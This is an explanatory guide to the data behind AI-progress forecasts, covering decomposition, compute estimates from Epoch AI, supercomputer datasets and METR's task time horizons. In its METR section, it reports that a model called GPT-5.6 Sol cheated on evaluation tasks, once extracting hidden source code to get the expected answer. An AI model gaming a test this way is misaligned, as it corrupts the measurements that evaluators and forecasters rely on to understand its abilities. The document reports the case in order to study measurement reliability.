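# Choosing data sources and interviewees for quantitative forecasts of AI progress

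## What an estimate needs from data and from people

A quantitative forecast of AI progress gives a number, usually with a range, for something nobody can observe yet, such as how much computation it will take to train the largest AI model of 2028 or how many junior programmers will have work in 2030. Governments and companies plan around such numbers. Forecasters usually calculate them from other quantities, called inputs, that somebody has recorded, measured or judged, so they must choose which data to use and whom to ask.

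That decision can change the estimate a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews attempts to forecast AI with roughly the intellectual range of a person. It finds that models based on computing power remain highly sensitive to their inputs, even where the modellers gave those inputs wide ranges, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models.

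### Breaking a quantity into inputs

Decomposition means splitting a quantity into parts that someone can estimate, then multiplying the estimates. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) opens with the example of estimating the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, but they would reject 100 million as too high and 1,000 as too low, so they do know something. Asking them how many households keep such animals and what share of those households would subscribe may draw out that knowledge.

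Splitting an estimate into parts doesn't always make it more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and assigned them at random to estimate quantities either outright or in parts. They scored each answer by its error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller, so a perfect score is 1. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, splitting the problem cut the typical error ratio from 93 to just under 2. Estimates improved for five of the six problems with very large answers, but got worse for three of the four with small answers. The largest decline was for yearly immigration from Argentina, where the ratio rose from about 5 to 47. Participants disagreed about each part of that problem as widely as about the whole, so splitting it only added chances for error.

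Decomposing an estimate helps when the target is hard to guess, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all push the result in the same direction. For example, if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

It is established practice among cost estimators to define what they are estimating before they collect data. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) for people who must estimate the cost of a ship or a computer system before it is built. GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* lists twelve steps. The first five are to state the estimate's purpose, plan the work, define the thing being estimated, break it into elements, and set the ground rules. The sixth is to obtain data, and the seventh is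 to make the point estimate.

An example from AI shows why the definition should come first. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company could run about a million copies of its best system at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. This could be counted as a million researchers or as fifty million. Either count is defensible, but they call for different data, and a forecaster who picks a dataset before choosing between them will end up with whichever definition its compilers used. Gathering data before settling on a number guards against a different fault, because forecasters who already have a figure in mind can usually find a source that agrees with it.

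GAO treats the order as flexible, and estimators may repeat the middle steps several times. GAO's *Data Collection* describes cases where the figures exist but are classified or commercially sensitive, so the estimator must change the approach to fit the available data. Forecasters constantly face this problem with AI companies. Changing the approach does little harm as long as the forecaster says plainly that the quantity being estimated has changed.

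### Records, measurements and what people can tell

Records are figures that an organisation keeps for its own purposes, such as payrolls, invoices or a hospital's register of patients. They cover many cases and don't depend on anyone's memory, but they omit whatever the organisation had no reason to write down. A measurement is a figure that a researcher produces for the question at hand, for example by running a model on known hardware and timing it. It can be very precise, but only for the conditions tested.

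The remaining kinds of evidence come from people. A survey puts the same questions to many people and shows how their behaviour or opinions vary, but it cannot establish that their answers are true. Interviews reach fewer people but let them raise things the interviewer did not think to ask about. They help identify which inputs matter and what a column in a dataset actually counts, but are poor for estimating how common something is. In structured elicitation, an organiser uses a fixed procedure to obtain numbers and uncertainty ranges from experts. This helps where no data exist, though the results are still judgements.

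An estimate from public health shows how data and judgement fit together, and how much the result can depend on the judgement. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, worked on a model of how many men in London who have sex with men were living with HIV in 2012. Sexual health clinics had recorded 35,121 of these men as visitors, offered tests to 30,570, tested 29,529 and found 855 infections. The clinics had no data on infection among the men who weren't offered a test or declined one, so the modellers made assumptions, for instance that the infection rate among those who declined was higher than among those tested but no higher than 15%. On this basis they estimated that 804 men had undiagnosed HIV, with a standard deviation of 320. When they removed both the clinic data and the assumptions, and instead used an anonymous survey of 85 clinic visitors (four of whom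 tested positive) to set the rate among visitors, the estimate rose to 5,149, with a standard deviation of 3,280.

The same study illustrates sampling frames and selection effects. A sampling frame is the list of people or things from which a researcher draws a sample. The survey of 85 included only men who had been to a clinic in the past year, so even a larger sample would have missed men who had not. A selection effect is an error that arises because those included differ from those left out. Another survey recruited men at selected venues, where infection was probably more common than among gay and bisexual men in general. Jackson and colleagues therefore used only the ratio of the odds of infection between clinic visitors and other men from that survey, not the infection rate. They assumed that this ratio also holds outside the venues.

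A figure's primary source is the place where someone first recorded or measured it. A secondary source repeats, summarises or transforms figures from elsewhere. GAO's *Sources of Data* tells estimators to use primary data whenever they can, because they can usually trace them to an audited document. It lists interviews and subject experts as both primary and secondary sources, which makes sense because an engineer is a primary source when she reports what she timed last week and a secondary one when she repeats a figure from a newsletter. When only secondary data are available, GAO wants the estimator to find out what they represent, how old they are and whether they are complete. Data that pass may go into the estimate, and they are in any case useful for checking it.

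GAO also warns that a contractor's proposed cost tends to follow what the customer can spend, and that in a competition a low figure helps to win the contract. So the estimator should compare the proposal with similar data and visit the contractor to ask where the numbers came from. GAO's example is the logistics software for the F-35 fighter, which the Defense Department expected to cost $16.7 billion over 56 years. Officials had used the contractor's figures for materials because, they said, no earlier programme was comparable. But versions of the software had been in use since 2010, and the department could have looked at what those had cost. AI forecasters often hear that nothing comparable exists, and that claim deserves the same check.

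### How many AI researchers could a company run at once?

Suppose a company has an AI model that can do a researcher's work, and someone wants to know how many such researchers it could run simultaneously. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so one can calculate:

researchers at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second that match one researcher

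Suppose the first input is uncertain by a factor of 1.2 either way, the second by a factor of 2 (the true value could be half or double the best guess), and the third by a factor of 10. These numbers are illustrative, but the sources below show that they are not arbitrary.

Because the inputs multiply and divide, it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add and subtract. If the errors are independent, their variances add, even for inputs that divide. If all three factors describe the same level of confidence, say 90%, the variance each input contributes is proportional to the square of its factor's logarithm.

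| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | Logarithm (base 10) | Squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.2 | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Tokens per second per chip | 2 | 0.301 | 0.091 | 8.3% |
| Tokens per second that match one researcher | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 91.2% |

The squares sum to 1.097, and the square root of that is 1.047. Since 10 to the power 1.047 is about 11, the answer is uncertain by a factor of about 11 either way. Halving the logarithmic range of the third input, from a factor of 10 to about 3.2, would reduce the sum to 0.347 and the overall factor to about 4. Knowing the number of chips exactly would only reduce the overall factor from 11.2 to 11.1. A forecaster with a month to work should therefore spend most of it on the third input.

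The number of chips will probably come from a company's own disclosure, converted by an outside group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It based this on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI had disclosed. A second calculation, from reported spending on cloud computing, gave 1.64 million. The range is a little wider than a factor of 1.2 either way, but this hardly matters, because even with a factor of 1.4, chips would account for only 2% of the total variance.

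GAO's three checks, on what a figure represents, whether it is complete and how old it is, reveal larger problems. The figure probably represents the power of the computing equipment alone, though Epoch AI leaves a 10% chance that it covers the whole building. It probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, which could add as much as 25%. OpenAI's capacity was 0.6 gigawatts only a year before, so a figure twelve months out of date could be wrong by a factor of three.

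Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a rival with an interest in the comparison, had written for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists reasons the two ratios might differ even if the memo is accurate, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. It gave the memo a wider margin of error than OpenAI's disclosure about itself.

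The natural source for tokens per second per chip is measurement. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated from hardware specifications how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large model whose design is public. It then corrected the result against 111 test runs of that model's predecessor, which lowered it from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000, or about 5,600 per chip. That change is within the factor of 2, but the figure is for short requests. With 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the output of all the world's chips of this generation falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million, a fortyfold difference. If a forecaster has not decided what length of task the AI researchers will work on, tokens per second per chip is uncertain by a factor of about 6 either way, and its share of the variance rises from 8% to nearly 40%.

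The chip count is in H100 equivalents, but the speed is per GB200, which Epoch AI counts as about two and a half H100s. Multiplying the published figures without converting them would overstate the answer by roughly that factor, far more than the uncertainty about the number of chips. GAO names inconsistent definitions of this sort as a common problem in collecting data.

The third input, tokens per unit of useful work, has no good source. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates it in two ways for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second counts the tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has timed on human programmers, and gives 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day. *AI energy forecasts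 may be missing large scale inference* calls this input a "less measured variable" and proposes tracking whether future systems stay between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens per working day. The range from 240,000 to, say, 24 million is hundredfold, or a factor of ten either side of 2.4 million.

When data on a quantity is missing, a forecaster can use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, but the two may differ a lot. For example, Meta's staff reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. That figure measures how much people use while still doing the job themselves, and a model might need a quite different amount to do the job without them. Better evidence would come from giving the same research tasks to people and to the model and logging the tokens. Designing such a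 test takes domain experts, people with specialist knowledge of the subject of a question. A working AI researcher could say what a day's research consists of, and an engineer who runs models for customers could say how fast a chip is.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 amounted to 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks the model can do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. That range is wider than the illustrative factor of 11. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000 for the same hardware.

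The arithmetic in the table also assumed independent errors, and here they may not be. Long, difficult tasks slow each chip down and probably take more tokens per day of research, and both effects reduce the number of researchers. If all three errors fell the same way, the overall factor would be 1.2 × 2 × 10 = 24. (Errors can also coincide because several sources trace back to one dataset.)

### When more searching stops being worthwhile

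Information is valuable to a decision-maker if it is likely to improve the decision, and this value can be calculated. Jackson and colleagues define the value of perfect information about an input as the expected loss that a decision-maker would avoid by learning that input exactly. When the task is to give a single best estimate and the loss is the squared error, this value is the variance that learning the input would remove. The squared logarithms in the table are therefore, up to a constant, upper limits on the value of research into each input, since real research leaves some uncertainty.

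*Quantifying the Value of Information*, a chapter in a book on measurement, suggests that people who knew how valuable each measurement would be would measure quite different things, and perhaps fewer of them. It also describes the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure whatever is easy and then disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value. Forecasters of AI progress could easily make this mistake with chip counts.

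An input that accounts for much of the variance isn't always the best one to research, because data on it may be hard to get. In the HIV model, Jackson and colleagues thought direct data would be hard to get on the inputs behind most of the uncertainty about diagnosed infections. The ranking of inputs also changes as research narrows their ranges. Once someone has halved the range of the third input in the chips example, tokens per second per chip accounts for 26% of the remaining variance, and an afternoon spent running a benchmark may be a better use of time.

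Searching for more evidence stops being worthwhile when the next piece would cost more than its expected value. Jackson and colleagues calculated this point for the survey of clinic visitors, using the version of the model without the clinic data. Each extra participant cost about £17, and they assumed that health officials would pay £5,000 to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate from 3,271 to 2,771. Each new participant adds less precision than the one before, and the best number of participants was 166, at a total cost of about £2,800. If the officials valued precision twice as highly, the best number would be 315.

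Few forecasters can do that calculation, but there are rougher tests. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, considers further research only if perfect information would be worth more than the research costs. This test is quick because it doesn't require designing the research first, but it can only rule research out. For personal decisions such as choosing a career, *When To Find More Information* suggests a rule of thumb of spending up to perhaps 5% of what is at stake on thinking the decision through.

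A forecaster can sometimes stop looking for data immediately, because no plausible finding would change the answer. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff combined. The low end of the range for how many digital workers OpenAI's chips could run is forty times that, so no more data is needed to tell whether they could outnumber those staff. If the question is whether the number exceeds ten million, the range doesn't settle it, and a better figure for tokens per researcher would be worth finding.

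## Training compute: rebuilding numbers that companies do not publish

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical capacity its chips have, but developers seldom disclose how much computation they used to train a particular model. Many forecasts of AI capabilities start from this number, called training compute. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, so forecasters fit a line to the past growth of training compute and extend the line. Many of the data points they use are estimates from Epoch AI's database of AI models, which goes back to 1950.

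### Which models the database holds

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the rules for adding a model to its database. The model must learn from data, someone must have trained it, and reliable documentation must exist. Staff then mark it as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more), has over a million monthly users, beat the best existing results when it appeared, or is historically important. They can also mark other models as notable at their discretion. Staff usually add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

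These rules create a selection effect. An expensive model qualifies on cost alone, but a cheap one has to be popular, influential or unusually good, so the notable models are a poor guide to how much compute a typical model uses in training. The selection effect distorts a trend fitted to the very largest models less.

Most entries have no compute figure at all. Epoch AI has one for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%.

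### Counting operations and counting chips

When a developer doesn't report training compute, Epoch AI mainly estimates it in one of two ways:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. To process one token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four operations per parameter, which makes six in total. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, it is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

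Both methods can be used for Llama 2-70B because Meta documented it unusually well. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. It also reported 1.72 million hours on chips with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 40%. The results differ by 9%, and would agree if utilisation had been 43.5%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since developers rarely report utilisation. Its database has a utilisation value for only 63 models.

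If too little is known for either method, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to models for which both are known. Anyone studying how compute affects test scores needs to exclude these entries, because otherwise their results will partly reproduce the fitted curves.

Each entry has a confidence label that represents a 90% range. "Confident" means the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The label reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter and training data figures. GPT-4, the usual starting point for recent trends, is labeled Speculative because its compute estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and how long it ran.

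### An estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without saying how much compute it had used. To work out what the training run cost, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and another group's estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September. Multiplying the ranges for chip count and duration by the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 (989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic) and the usual utilisation of 30–50% gives an estimate of training compute in FLOP.

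| Input | Low | High | Uncertain by a factor of | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 1.58 | 57% |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.35 | 25% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.29 | 18% |

The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and 39%. They give an estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10% error in any input causes a 10% error in the result. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of 1.8 either way, from 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶. If all three inputs were too high or too low together, the factor would be 2.8.

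Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so each has a one in five chance of excluding the true value. The calculation treats the utilisation range the same way. The table's estimate also depends on two assumptions, that OpenAI trained the model at that site and that it used 16-bit arithmetic. If it used 8-bit arithmetic, the chips' peak speed would be at least 50% higher. If it trained the model somewhere else, the satellite images show the wrong building, and the error would not show up in the calculation.

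Utilisation matters more for newer models because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The model spends much of the time generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a utilisation range of 1–10% for reinforcement learning in its appendix. In a run that consisted entirely of reinforcement learning, utilisation would account for about four-fifths of the variance instead of 18%.

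### News reports, filings and company statements

Epoch AI often gets the inputs to these estimates second-hand. Its figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending come from press reports on documents that investors saw in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. One item was $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted the full $2 billion, which brought its estimate of research and development spending to $5 billion. If it had assumed four years, the estimate would have been $7 billion.

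Stock market filings are better, because a company listing its shares has to report its spending to investors. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared the spending on research computing in their filings with estimates of what their released models cost to train. Final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A forecaster who estimates a company's largest training run from its total compute has to assume a value for this share, which varied by more than a factor of two across these three companies.

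Even these shares depend on guesses. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only narrow that model's cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments.

Executives' statements fill other gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes the head of xAI as saying that the main phase of Grok 3's training took ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. An estimate based on such a multiple can only be as accurate as the estimate for the earlier model. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It describes xAI's public statements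 as often vague.

Dividing one published figure by another is a quick test of such estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that in 246 million chip-hours of 16-bit arithmetic would require 57% utilisation, which is above the typical range. Perhaps xAI used some 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the figures is somewhat off. The mismatch is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between the Grok 4 estimate and the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 3.

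### Fivefold growth, and where the data stop

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. It estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3 used 23 times as much just under two years later, which also works out at about fivefold a year. But a rate calculated from two models is sensitive to an error in either estimate. If GPT-4 used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the growth rate falls to 2.9 times a year, and if it used a third as much, the rate rises to 9. A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to such errors, provided that they are not all alike.

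In late September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, someone should have trained a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed or companies no longer publish enough detail for anyone to tell whether it has.

Companies publish little detail about training, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, so outsiders cannot count operations. The approximate number of chips is public. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive giving that figure and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Neither man says in the article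 how long the run lasted. If each chip is worth two and a half H100s and utilisation was 40%, every 30 days would add about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A one-month run would then be about as large as the estimate for GPT-4.5, and a five-month run would be more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. As of October, no outside group appears to have published an estimate for Astra or any other closed model of 2026.

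The same article shows why a forecaster should check the primary source. It describes the 100,000 chips as 100,000 "server racks". Each of these racks holds 72 chips, so a reader who took that literally would count 7.2 million chips, several times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

### GPT-5 and the bias from missing models

Missing models distort a trend mainly when they differ from the ones in the data. They often do, because a company has more reason to talk about an impressively large training run than about one that used less compute than its last.

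GPT-5 is the best example. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. A forecaster who filled the missing figure from the trend would have entered roughly that number. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, let alone 10²⁷ FLOP.

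OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Epoch AI's case is indirect. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the main phase of learning from text, as for everything after it. New reinforcement learning methods then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Using these methods on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI therefore applied them to a smaller model.

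The effect on a trend can be large. OpenAI's training compute grew 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, based on the estimate above of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. If GPT-5, released in August 2025, used three times as much compute as GPT-4, growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be only 1.6-fold a year. The threefold figure is an assumption, but Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied the compute of the largest models by 56 over that period.

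Both trends can be right, because the largest models were not always the best ones. The trend for the largest models suits a forecast of how much electricity the biggest training run will need, and GPT-5's absence hardly affects it. In a forecast of what the best models will be able to do, the same trend would overstate how fast compute was growing. Neither trend measures the total compute used to develop a model, which probably rose from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

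### A dataset that covers a tenth to a fifth of the world

Company secrecy also limits data on AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The researchers searched company announcements, existing lists and about 20,000 web pages. They estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

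They calculated that share by comparing their totals with outside estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and companies had bought. Coverage was very uneven. The dataset holds 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s but under 4% of the chips that Google makes for itself, and 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. Nvidia and its customers both gain from publicity about the customers' projects. Google doesn't sell its chips to other companies, so it has little reason to announce where they are.

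Pilz and colleagues discarded 355 of their 825 entries, including planned systems, possible duplicates and systems that might be spread over several sites, and did not try to fill in systems missing from their data. They reported shares only by country and by public or private ownership, not by individual company or chip type, where uneven coverage would distort the results most. In their data, private companies' share of performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true shift may be larger.

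The country shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, are less certain. The researchers could check their total for China against a market research firm's, which implied that the dataset covered 10–20% of Chinese capacity, but they found no reliable total for any other country. If the dataset covered 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the American lead would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. If those coverage rates were reversed, the lead would be 10 to 1.

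### Checks before fitting a line

1. Decide whether the line should describe the largest models, the best models or all research computing, and record which version of the data it uses. Epoch AI defines a "frontier" model in its field guide as one of the top 5 by training compute at release, but in the Epoch AI database FAQ it is one of the top 10.

2. Read the notes on the entries that matter most. Estimates derived from each other, such as those for Grok 3 and Grok 4, are not independent evidence.

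3. Fit the line again without the Speculative entries, and ask whether the errors change over time. If every utilisation figure is 20% too high, the line moves down when they are corrected but its slope stays the same. If utilisation has been falling as reinforcement learning takes up more of each run, and the estimates ignore this, the slope is too steep.

4. Vary the selection. Epoch AI found that the growth rate barely changed when it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models, or started in 2017, 2018 or 2019. This is reassuring about the choice of cut-off, but all of those selections lack the same undisclosed models. To test for that, add a high and a low guess for each missing model and see how far the line moves.

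5. Compare the result with data that have different gaps. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the computing speed needed for the largest training runs grew 3.4-fold a year, and that of the largest company-owned systems 3.0-fold, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since some of their systems came from Epoch AI's model database. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. That is a limit on what a company can train at a single site, and in Astra's case it is still unknown how much of the available capacity OpenAI used, or for how long.

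## Task length: many forecasts drawn from one dataset

Training compute is an input to a model, but most people who use forecasts care more about what the model can do. The most widely used measure of this is the time horizon, the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR publishes the main series, and its chart has become so prominent that AI companies compete for a high place on it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

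Models soon get nearly full marks on any fixed test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by putting three sets of tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A single trend line can then cover models ranging from those that could barely write a coherent paragraph to those that write complex programs.

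### From human times to a horizon

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest over 20 hours. One of the long tasks is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Human experts take 23 hours and 37 minutes on average to do it, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

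METR pays contractors to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the contractors as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it mostly uses an expert's or researcher's estimate.

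The AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

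A forecaster quoting a horizon therefore has to say which reading it is, since the two differ tenfold here. Both readings come from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

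### Weak points in the data

In version 1.1, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

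METR's decision to ignore failed human attempts has the opposite effect, lowering its horizon estimates. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that including these failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

The fitted curve also distorts horizon estimates, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and the curve flattens to fit those failures. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. The March 2026 correction addressed a similar fault. METR removed a term from its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too flat, which reduced recent models' 50%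 horizons by up to 20%. Figures from the January release predate this correction.

A few tasks can also change a result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them; it happened to do very well on a handful that involved optimising code. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval for this model as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

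By the summer the suite had too few hard tasks. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data on several of the long tasks. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

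On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on a newer set of tasks. The new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Faisal took both figures from The Information, so they are third-hand.

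Forecasters should check for a jump before joining points from the new suite to the old series. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 35%, though neither model had changed.

### Which years to fit

The January release gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on where the data start. The last column of the table applies each to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a measured horizon of 320 minutes:

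horizon after d days = 320 minutes × 2^(d / doubling time)

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The choice of start date changes the projection fivefold, much more than the March correction does. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a projection of 26 to 57 hours. The projections from the other two windows are both outside that range. A forecaster who picks one window and reports only its statistical error will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

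*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this went wrong for her. In mid-January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative. If the reported working week means about 40 hours, the outcome was around her 80th percentile and close to the projection from the 2023 window. The comparison is loose because the November figure comes from different tasks.

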